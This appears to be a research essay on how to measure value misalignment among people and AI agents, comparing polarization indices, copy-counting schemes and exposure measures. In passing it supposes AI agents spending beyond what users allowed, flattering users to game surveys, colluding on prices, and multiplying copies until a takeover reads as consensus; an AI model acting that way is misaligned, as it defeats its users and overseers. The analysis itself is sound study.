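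A model can match a population's answers to each question separately and still misrepresent the population. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like ten groups such as Germans, women or conservatives. They either described the group in the prompt or used a version of the model trained on Reddit posts from forums for that group. They collected 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions and used the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and total variation for the rest.

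The trained versions matched people's answers to single questions better for eight of the ten groups. The unmodified model's answers were less varied than people's, and describing the group in the prompt made them even less varied. The trained versions often overstated disagreement within a group. Williams and colleagues then checked whether questions that tended to get high scores from the same groups in the human data also did so in the model's answers. The correlation between the model's pattern and the human pattern was 0.09 for the trained versions and 0.16 for the prompts, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data.

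Averaging distances over separate questions hides this failure, just as it hides the difference between two blocs and four overlapping groups. But the evidence that prompts do better than training is weak. The trained versions did slightly better on a second measure, the typical size of the error in each correlation (0.64 against 0.68). Both measures also use only the average answers of ten groups, so they can't show which opinions go together within a group.

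### Are the models all alike?

If a single model doesn't reproduce the variety within a population, several different models together might. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested this while building its Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. In a separate survey, 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between prepared answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. The answers varied on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to score the replies.

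People's preferences were spread widely in every country. The models' English replies were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, and the paper reports that they align with only 41 per cent of human preferences. This figure is the share of people whose scores on both dimensions are at least as high as the models' lowest. Like spread, the gap between the two most extreme members, it can change greatly because of a single outlier. If one model had scored 0 on both dimensions, the figure would have been 100 per cent, even with the other 20 unchanged.

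Part of the difference in variety is also noise. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, and about 70 per cent of the requests concerned these two dimensions. If those requests were split equally between the two, a person's score on each dimension was an average of about seven choices, while a model's was an average of about 21 replies. Someone who chose at random would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. But noise can't explain why nearly all the models are on the same side.

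The models can produce other answers. When the researchers sampled four replies to a request in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional reply. When they asked a single model to write four replies representing diverse values, 60 per cent of the sets did.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured similarity in open-ended writing. They collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. An embedding model converted each reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The index was the average similarity between pairs of replies, where 1 means identical. The average was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases for replies from the same model, and ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 for replies from different models.

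One minus this average is the Greenberg index, with distances taken from the embedding model. The index is hard to interpret without a baseline. Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, but they share no topic or format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lowest figure Jiang and colleagues found between models. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Model replies are therefore still somewhat uniform, but much less so than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

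An average also can't show whether replies form one cluster or two. Jiang and colleagues described the time metaphors as forming two visible clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. But when Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 replies from the original study, 90 per cent mentioned a river and 3 per cent weaving, which is closer to Near-consensus than to Two extreme camps.

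Neither study has a human comparison group, so nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, so people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Differences in values between models

Models that sound alike can still make different choices when values conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, for example between following a user's instructions and giving a business honest advice. They scored 12 models' replies from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it) and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. More than 70,000 requests produced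 substantial disagreement. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Gemini models tended to prioritize emotional depth. OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritize efficiency.

The standard deviation depends on which models are in the sample. Zhang and colleagues used five Claude models, five OpenAI models, one Gemini and one Grok, and counted disagreement as high when the standard deviation was at least 1.5. If the five Claude models score 4 points above the other seven, the standard deviation is 2.0. If only Gemini scores 4 points above the other eleven, it is 1.1, below the threshold. A developer with many models in the sample therefore has more influence on what counts as high disagreement, just as an agent with many copies has more influence on the misalignment score.

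Unlike the misalignment score, this index has passed a test against a separate outcome. Zhang and colleagues checked the replies of the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for its models. All five broke the rules in 9.7 per cent of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they disagreed least. Language models judged the replies and agreed only moderately with one another, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

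*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found more uniformity. It measured how often models favored one value over another in everyday dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash all favored exploration and growth most often and benevolence and connection least often. This is compatible with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, who designed their requests to be difficult. Two models can also have the same average win rate for a value while disagreeing on individual dilemmas.

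### Opinion camps among AI agents

Agents that start with similar opinions may still split into camps once they interact. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks of agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers gave them confirmation bias. It also cites a study in which thousands of agents formed their own networks and became polarized. In another study, agents moved towards agreement in debates, but *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) notes that those agents were deliberately uniform. These experiments used different agents and networks, so their results may not conflict.

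The choice of index could also affect the results. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) measures polarization as the variance of agents' beliefs, which can fall when agents gather into two tighter blocs. *GraphWake* (2026) uses the variance together with a version of the Esteban–Ray index that first sorts agents into supporters and opponents of a position. This avoids treating every agent as its own group, but it divides any population with members on both sides into two camps. Ten-way spread has no camps, but splitting it at its midpoint and placing each half at its average position raises its Esteban–Ray score at α = 1 from 0.037 to 0.14, which is higher than the 0.05 for Two moderate camps.

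Both indices use numerical opinions, so they may miss other kinds of convergence. Berjawi et al. (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, placed persistently biased agents among neutral ones. The agents' rhetoric became very similar, sometimes even when their opinion scores moved only moderately.

### The same question in different words

All these comparisons assume that a model has a fairly stable position to measure. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions about values, using 30 versions of the instructions that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 per cent), the variation within the model, from rewording and repetition, was greater than the variation between models.

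Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. The same change moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1 units. A researcher who used only one wording could therefore place Mistral near the wrong country.

Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio can be high either because a model's answers are unstable or because the models are so similar that even slight instability exceeds the differences between them. The ratio adds the noise from rewording to the noise from repetition, which they chose as a cautious upper bound. If each contributed 0.6 and the models differed by 1, the ratio would be 1.2, but the usual formula for independent errors would give 0.85.

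*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found large changes in models' answers after reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of text. Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, report that their results held up when they reordered the options and changed the prompt. Both findings can be true, since an average over 1,498 questions may be stable even when individual answers are not.

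A model that gives inconsistent answers can also look like a diverse population. If it answers yes to 60 of 100 wordings of a question and no to the rest, its pooled answers match a population that is split 60–40. But the people in that population may each have a firm opinion, while the model's answer depends on the wording. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests for this inconsistency with 115,000 pairs of prompts that frame opposite sides of a public debate. A language model judges whether the two replies express similar views, and the results vary widely between models. The index measures only consistency, so a model whose replies always supported a view nobody holds could get a perfect score.

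### Same answer, different understanding

A stable answer can still mislead if the model and the people understand the question differently. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish divergence, which is judging the same thing differently, from representational misalignment, which is having different mental pictures of it. Early astronomers disagreed about whether the sun or the Earth was at the center of the universe, but both groups made similar predictions about where planets would appear in the sky. If asked how likely an eclipse was on a certain date, they would have given nearly the same answer, so the distance between their answers would have been close to 0 despite their disagreement.

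The same can happen with an AI agent that spends money. Suppose a user and an agent both say that the agent must always ask before spending. The user counts renewing a subscription as spending, but the agent treats it as leaving a setting unchanged. Both are at 0 on the scale used for the test populations, so they agree on every index in this report, yet the agent renews the subscription without asking. A distance between two positions is meaningful only if both sides interpret the scale the same way.

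Researchers can look for such differences by asking each side how similar various things are and comparing the patterns in their answers. Here, they could ask about renewing a subscription, buying a new one and keeping a setting. The user would rate renewing as more like buying, and the agent would rate it as more like keeping a setting. This method requires many judgments, whereas a single answer can reveal a divergence.

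More evidence can help resolve a disagreement between people who diverge, but it may not help those who represent the problem differently. For example, astronomers who put the Earth at the center and those who put the sun there both saw that stars appear the same size all year. The first group took this to mean that the stars are always equally far away, and the second that they are too distant for the Earth's movement to visibly change their size.

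Training on human feedback could make such differences harder to find, because it reduces divergence but may not change how the model represents the subject. Oktar and colleagues warn that a model could remain badly misaligned but lose the ability to express a disagreement that would reveal the misalignment.

People don't fully share representations either. Oktar and colleagues cite research on words for common animals and politicians, which estimated that 10 to 30 versions of even simple concepts exist in the population. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places models and human survey respondents in the same ten-dimensional space and finds that the models cluster around a concentrated core of values. This is evidence that the models answer alike, but placing them in the same space as the respondents doesn't establish that both groups mean the same thing by the same answers.

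## Which properties a misalignment metric should have

Researchers designed most of these indices for people. Unlike a person, an AI agent can run as thousands of copies and usually acts for somebody else, so a property that makes sense in a survey of voters may be a defect in a metric that covers both people and AI agents.

The table compares the main indices. In the second column, one of two equal camps splits into two factions whose views stay close. In the "copying" column, one AI agent opposes 99 humans, then runs as 99 copies and later as 9,900.

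| Index | A camp splits | Extra weight for large groups | Depends on distance | Copying a lone opponent | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractionalization | Rises | No | No | Up, then down | Group shares |
| Greenberg | Barely changes | No | Yes | Up, then down | Shares, distances |
| Esteban–Ray (α = 1) | Falls | Yes | Yes | Up, then down | Shares, distances |
| Reynal-Querol | Falls | Yes | No | Up, then down | Group shares |
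| Wolfson (without dividing by the median) | Barely changes | No | Yes | Up, then down | Positions on a scale |
| Wasserstein (*p* = 1) | Barely changes | No | Yes | Up, then down | Positions on a scale |
| Effort to consensus (α = β = 1) | Barely changes | No | Yes | Up, then down | Positions on a scale |
| Variance | Barely changes | No | Yes | Up, then down | Positions on a scale |
| Bimodality coefficient | Barely changes | No | No | No change | Positions on a scale |
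| Van der Eijk (reversed) | Falls if the factions give different answers | No | Partly | Up, then down | Ordered answers |
| Misalignment score | Rises if all goals are exclusive | No | Through conflict values | Up, then down | Goals, conflict values, weights |

Copying agents in a population with two positions doesn't change the bimodality coefficient, but only because the coefficient gives every such population the same score. All of the indices count humans and AI agents in the same way.

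### The number and size of groups

Whether a score should rise with the number of groups depends on what the groups are fighting over. In Esteban and Ray's conflict model, fractionalization matters when the winning groups divide a private prize among themselves, and polarization matters when the winners impose one policy on everyone.

This strengthens the case for a polarization term when one AI policy binds everyone, such as a rule on which benefit claims a government's system may reject without human review. Nobody can choose a different version of that rule. The case for fractionalization is stronger when groups compete for something divisible, such as computing time or appointment slots. It is also stronger when people have separate assistants that bargain in pairs. Those assistants needn't form groups, and fractionalization gives the chance that two of them want different things.

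This is an inference from a model of human conflict and has not been tested on AI agents. The model also does not specify which groups matter. AI agents could form groups by developer, user or task, and each grouping would give a different score.

The inference also depends on cohesion, the degree to which members act for their group. Esteban and Ray consider a variant in which cohesion equals λ, the public share of the prize. In a large population, the intensity of conflict is then about λ[λ*P* + (1 − λ)*F*], where *P* is polarization and *F* is fractionalization. If the prize is purely private (λ = 0), there is no conflict, however many groups there are. Copies of one model may or may not act together easily when the prize is money, and if they don't, the case for fractionalization is weaker.

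A mediator might want the number of groups to count even when one policy binds everyone, because each faction is another party to satisfy.

The extra weight for large groups also depends on their cohesion. For people, cohesion represents solidarity, but for AI agents it is safer to interpret it as an ability to coordinate. Esteban and Ray let cohesion vary with group size, as *p*ᵋ for a group with share *p*, so the polarization term becomes the sum of *p*ᵢ²⁺ᵋ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ. This is the usual index when ε = 0. When ε = −1, doubling a group's size halves its cohesion, and the term becomes the Greenberg index, which gives large groups no extra weight.

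A metric should give large groups extra weight only if there is evidence that their members can act together. People who worry about small minorities would object even then, because the extra weight leaves a group of 5 per cent with almost no effect on the metric.

### How much is at stake

A metric for people and AI agents should depend on how severe a conflict is. The conflict value in Kierans and colleagues' score is only the probability that two goals are incompatible. A conflict over a $5 subscription that is certain to happen gets a value of 1, while a 1 per cent chance that an agent empties a $10,000 account gets 0.01, even though the expected losses are $5 and $100. Importance weights can correct some of this, but the agent's weight counts as much as the user's.

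A better starting point is Esteban and Ray's distance, which is how much a group loses by living under another group's policy. A researcher could express each loss as a fraction of the largest loss considered.

Losses may also level off, since an agent that has emptied an account can't take more from it. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that a polarization index can allow for this if it is not required to satisfy the drifting axiom.

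In the example above, even a rough estimate of the losses is better than treating the subscription as the more serious conflict, though some people would object that nobody can compare one person's loss with another's.

### Copies, clones and whom to count

Voting theorists have studied a related problem since the 1980s. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split the vote, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

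Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never affects whether the winner comes from the set, or whether any particular candidate outside it wins. The usual rule, that the candidate with the most votes wins, fails this test.

Copies of an AI agent are more like people who vote twice than like Tideman's clones, which are options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) treats cloned options and double voting as separate problems, and both arise for a misalignment metric.

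Cloned options, where the same goal is listed more than once in different words, are the easier problem. Suppose a researcher lists "ask before spending" and "get approval before spending" as two goals. If the metric treats all goals as mutually exclusive, the score rises even though disagreement has not. Setting the conflict between these two goals to 0 prevents this increase.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-identical answers to data on people's preferences can substantially change what AI models learn from it with the standard method. Their alternative method gives less weight to answers that resemble others. When they tested both methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models as raters, the duplicates affected the standard method significantly more.

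Duplicate voters are harder to deal with. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study rules under which nobody gains by casting the same vote twice and nobody is worse off for having voted. They prove that under such a rule an identical extra vote never changes the result. Because nobody gains by voting twice, the voter must like the result without the extra vote at least as much as the result with it. Because nobody is worse off for having voted, an extra voter with the same preferences must like the result with the extra vote at least as much as the result without it. Voters in the model are never indifferent between two results, so the results must be the same. But if voters can have any preferences, no such rule treats all the options alike.

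A disagreement index based only on members' positions cannot both ignore copied agents and count how many people hold each position. If copying a member never changed the score, a group split 99 to 1 would score the same as one split 50 to 50 or 1 to 1, because the index would register only which positions exist. To count people and ignore copies, a researcher needs other information, such as who controls each agent.

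Weighting by similarity doesn't avoid this problem. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposes that similar items share some of their weight. That suits benchmark tasks or political quiz questions, but in a population it would also reduce the weight of 99 people who had reached the same view independently.

The next table compares three ways of counting, using an example in which a company's AI agent opposes 99 people. Each running copy of the agent makes as many decisions as one person. A principal is the person or organization an agent acts for.

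| What the researcher counts | 1 copy | 99 copies | 9,900 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Principals | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Influence (share of decisions) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Counting principals stops the manipulation. But if an agent counts only as part of its principal, the metric can't detect when the agent defies that principal, which is the conflict many people mean by misalignment. A company could also set up subsidiaries to gain extra principals.

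Counting influence works when the copies only divide the same work among themselves, because the score stays at 0.02. When the copies add influence, the score rises at first, as it should, but falls once the agent makes nearly all the decisions, so a takeover looks like agreement.

It seems best to count each person once and each principal's AI system once, as a separate member, however many copies run. If some copies pursue different goals, the copies split that system's single weight. The researcher would have to treat companies under common ownership as one principal, and should report the number of instances and their share of decisions separately. Someone studying a marketplace could reasonably prefer to count instances, since 9,900 copies take part in more transactions than one copy does.

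### Separate scores for each type of pair

The overall misalignment score is an average of the scores for human–human, human–AI and AI–AI pairs, weighted by the number of pairs of each type. Researchers can also report the three scores separately without collecting more data. The table shows three populations, each made up of 100 people with one AI agent each. All three populations have an overall score of 0.50.

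| Population | Human–human | Human–AI | AI–AI | Person and own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people oppose all agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People and agents both split evenly, and agents match their users | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |
| People and agents both split evenly, and agents oppose their users | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1 |

Splitting the score by type of pair reveals the first population but can't distinguish the other two. Only 100 of the 10,000 human–AI pairs consist of a person and their own agent, so a metric for personal assistants needs a fourth score for those pairs.

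The human–AI score also resists one kind of copying. If 99 people oppose an agent, the score is 1 however many copies of the agent there are. But adding obedient copies can still lower the score. With one opponent among 100 agents, 900 more obedient copies reduce it from 0.01 to 0.001, so the score still depends on how copies are counted.

*Beyond Alignment* reports evidence that these scores measure different things. A system of five agents using Grok 3 gave answers close to those of the cultures it represented, but the agents resembled one another. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more from one another but matched people less well.

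Even someone who thinks AI agents' goals matter only for their effects on people has a reason to keep the AI–AI score, because two agents that bid against each other can cost both their users money.

### One-way conflict and unequal power

An index needs separate measures of how much each of two conflicting members loses if the other gets its way and how likely each is to get its way. Esteban and Ray's main result allows the two losses to differ, so the polarization index can use each member's own loss. But because the index gives large groups extra weight, it then scores harm to the 10 in Near-consensus only a ninth as high as harm to the 90.

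A simple alternative is to calculate each person's exposure:

*E*ᵢ = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ is the share of decisions that member *j* controls, and *L*ᵢⱼ is what person *i* loses when *j* decides. In the example of 99 people and an AI agent that opposes them, suppose each person loses 1 whenever the agent decides. Average exposure is then 0.01 with one copy of the agent, 0.50 with 99 and 0.99 with 9,900. Exposure keeps rising as the agent's share of decisions grows, whereas the misalignment score rises and then falls.

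Average exposure can hide who suffers. If all 100 members of Near-consensus have equal influence, the average is 0.09 whichever group bears the losses. But each affected member's exposure is 0.90 if the small group bears them and only 0.10 if the large group does. The researcher should therefore also report the exposure of the worst-off group.

Exposure leaves out the agent's own weights, so a car doesn't improve its score by caring less about pedestrians. Kierans and colleagues' framework could also handle an indifferent but dangerous agent. They suggest allowing conflict between a goal and the absence of a goal when one agent tries to persuade another, and a researcher could do the same here.

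Exposure weights every person's losses equally, which keeps part of the fairness that Kierans and colleagues want, but it also accounts for the greater damage some agents can do. People who think AI agents have interests would want to include the agents' losses too.

### Combining issues without hiding the gravest

Kierans and colleagues average misalignment over problem areas partly because equal rises and falls in different areas cancel out. This is convenient for tracking an overall trend, but in their driving example it lets minor areas, such as speed, hide the conflict over hitting a pedestrian.

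Before seeing the scores, the researcher should choose the area with the gravest possible losses, and should always report its score separately. Reporting the highest score beside the average is better than reporting the average alone, because adding trivial areas doesn't lower the highest score, but that score may itself come from a trivial area in which everyone disagrees.

Someone allocating a limited budget may still prefer the average, since many small conflicts can do more total harm than a rare grave one. Averaging losses would suit that purpose better than averaging disagreement.

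Neither the average nor the highest score shows whether the same people oppose each other on every issue, which is the difference between the two blocs and the four overlapping groups in the earlier example. Where blocs could form, the researcher should also calculate one polarization index from people's positions on all the issues together.

### Estimation and gaming

A misalignment metric should rely on inputs that researchers can obtain. To measure misalignment between people and their own agents, researchers can ask the users. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed a 13-item questionnaire and tested it on 607 people. It covers whether users think an AI system understands their values and acts on them. A six-item version is short enough for repeated surveys.

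The questionnaire measures perceptions, so an agent could score well by flattering its user. The agent's own statements may be no more reliable. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model states with those it acts on. It codes the model's stance on each of ten values as −1, 0 or 1, adds up the gaps between statement and action, and divides by 20, the largest possible total. A model that reverses its stance on one value and moves from support to neutrality on two others scores (2 + 1 + 1)/20 = 0.20. The calculation treats a value that doesn't come up as neutral, so some gaps may only reflect the choice of scenario.

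A metric should therefore be based on what agents do, with questionnaires used to check what users notice. Observing behavior takes more resources, and some researchers would prefer fractionalization because it needs only group shares. That is a good reason to use fractionalization for a first look at a population, but a weaker reason to base a safety decision on it.

People can also exaggerate their ratings to sway the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives the example of three people who rate an AI model's answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5. If the first person claims a rating of 0, the average falls to 4, closer to their real rating of 3. The median stays at 6, so exaggerating doesn't help. But the median would also stay at 6 if the 0 were sincere, so it is a poor way to detect severe harm to a few people.

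People can also exaggerate importance weights, unless each person has a fixed number of points to divide among problem areas. Fixing the list of areas in advance would make this more workable and would also stop a developer from adding easy areas to lower the average misalignment score.

### One headline number or several

If policymakers set required alignment scores, as Kierans and colleagues suggest, a single number would let regulators set one threshold and the public follow one trend, and it would stop developers from picking the most flattering result from a list. Defenders of a single number can add that every decision involves weighing different concerns anyway, so it is better to do so openly in a formula.

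The objection to a single number is that improvement in one respect can hide deterioration in another. Fewer disagreements among AI agents could offset more conflict between people and their own assistants. The three populations in the earlier table also show that very different situations can share a score of 0.50.

A small, fixed set of numbers with a separate limit for each would address most of these concerns. A regulator could require that conflict between people and their own agents stay below one limit and exposure in the most serious area below another. The result would still be a single yes or no, but a developer couldn't compensate for a dangerous conflict by reducing harmless ones. However, any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a system just above one would fail however well it did elsewhere.

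The set of metrics has to stay small. With twenty, some would look alarming by chance alone, and few readers would know which ones mattered.

### Whether less disagreement is better

A low score can mean that agents have agreed on something harmful. If every purchasing agent in a market agreed to keep prices high, the AI–AI score would be 0. No index of disagreement among the agents can detect this harm, because the harm depends on what they agree about. The human–AI score would detect it only if people objected.

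Agreement may also come from a loss of diversity. In *Beyond Alignment*, AI agents saw one another's answers before they answered a survey about values. After one round, diversity fell in every system tested, by an average of 1.27 points on a 0–100 scale, and no system regained its original level in later rounds. The agents' similarity to the human reference groups generally rose slightly, so a metric that measured only human–AI alignment would have recorded an improvement.

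In the same study, groups of five agents voted on 13 public projects, with each agent choosing four projects in each of 20 runs. The group with the least diverse values concentrated its 400 votes on a few projects, while the most diverse group spread its votes more widely. The two groups represented different cultures, so diversity may not have caused the difference. Some of the measured diversity is also noise, because repeated sampling alone produced scores of 7 to 15.

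A misalignment metric should show whether AI agents moved toward people or people moved toward the agents. Suppose every person stands at 0 on some scale and every agent at 1. The distance between them disappears if the agents move to 0 or if the people move to 1, so a metric that records only the distance gives the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, the researcher needs the earlier positions of both sides, and ideally a comparison group of people who didn't use the agents. Even if people did move toward the agents, they may have changed their minds for good reasons.

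A metric also shouldn't treat all disagreement as a problem, because some of it doesn't need to be resolved. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* compares choosing an AI system to a group choosing a restaurant, where people who strongly disagree can split up and go to different places. Separate AI systems would likewise let groups keep their own values, but the systems might come into conflict and people might become needlessly divided. A single system would avoid conflict between AIs but impose one policy on everyone. Which is better depends partly on whether the issue requires a common rule.

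### A report on an invented apartment building

An apartment building has 100 residents, each with one AI assistant from the same developer. The assistants run as 340 instances, but a researcher counts each resident's assistant once and looks at three issues.

- **Spending.** Sixty residents want their assistant to ask before it spends money, and 40 don't. Seventy assistants ask. Five of the 60 have an assistant that doesn't ask, and 15 of the 40 have one that does.
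- **Door camera.** Half the residents want the camera at the entrance to record visitors, and half don't. The assistants vote on the setting, and all 100 favor recording.
- **Emergency calls.** Every resident wants their assistant to call an ambulance if they collapse. Two assistants would first wait for the resident to confirm.

The table shows the chance that the two members of a pair differ.

| Type of pair | Spending | Door camera | Emergency calls | Average |
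|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Human–human | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Human–AI | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| AI–AI | 0.42 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Resident and own assistant | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The overall score of 0.28 suggests moderate misalignment but doesn't show what to fix. Spending has the worst score in the first row, but this 0.48 disagreement among residents needs no fix because each resident can have a different setting. The useful figure is 0.20, which means 20 residents have an assistant with the wrong setting. The AI–AI score of 0.42 matters only when two assistants have to buy something together.

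Accounting for losses changes the order of priorities. Suppose a resident loses 0.05 from a wrong spending setting and 1 from a missed emergency call, on a scale where death is 1. If each problem is equally likely to arise, the average loss is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 for spending and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for emergency calls. Emergency calls should therefore come first, even though they have the lowest score in the first row, and the repair involves only two assistants.

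Polarization is relevant to the camera because one setting applies to everyone. Residents who oppose recording lose 0.6 if the camera records, and the others lose 0.2 if it doesn't. These losses are on a separate scale for privacy and security. The Esteban–Ray index for the residents is 0.5² × 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.10, out of a possible 0.25. Reporting the two losses separately also shows that the opponents have three times as much at stake.

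Exposure also accounts for who decides. Since the assistants control the setting and all favor recording, each opponent has an exposure of 0.6, and the average over all residents is 0.30. If a coin toss decided instead, the average would be 0.20. All 100 assistants come from one developer, so the AI–AI score of 0 could result from a shared default setting rather than independent agreement.

A year earlier, 70 residents had opposed recording, and the assistants held the same view as now. Since then, 20 residents have changed their minds, which lowered the human–AI score for the camera from 0.70 to 0.50 and raised disagreement among the residents from 0.42 to 0.51. The researcher would have to ask those residents why they changed their minds before counting the lower human–AI score as progress.
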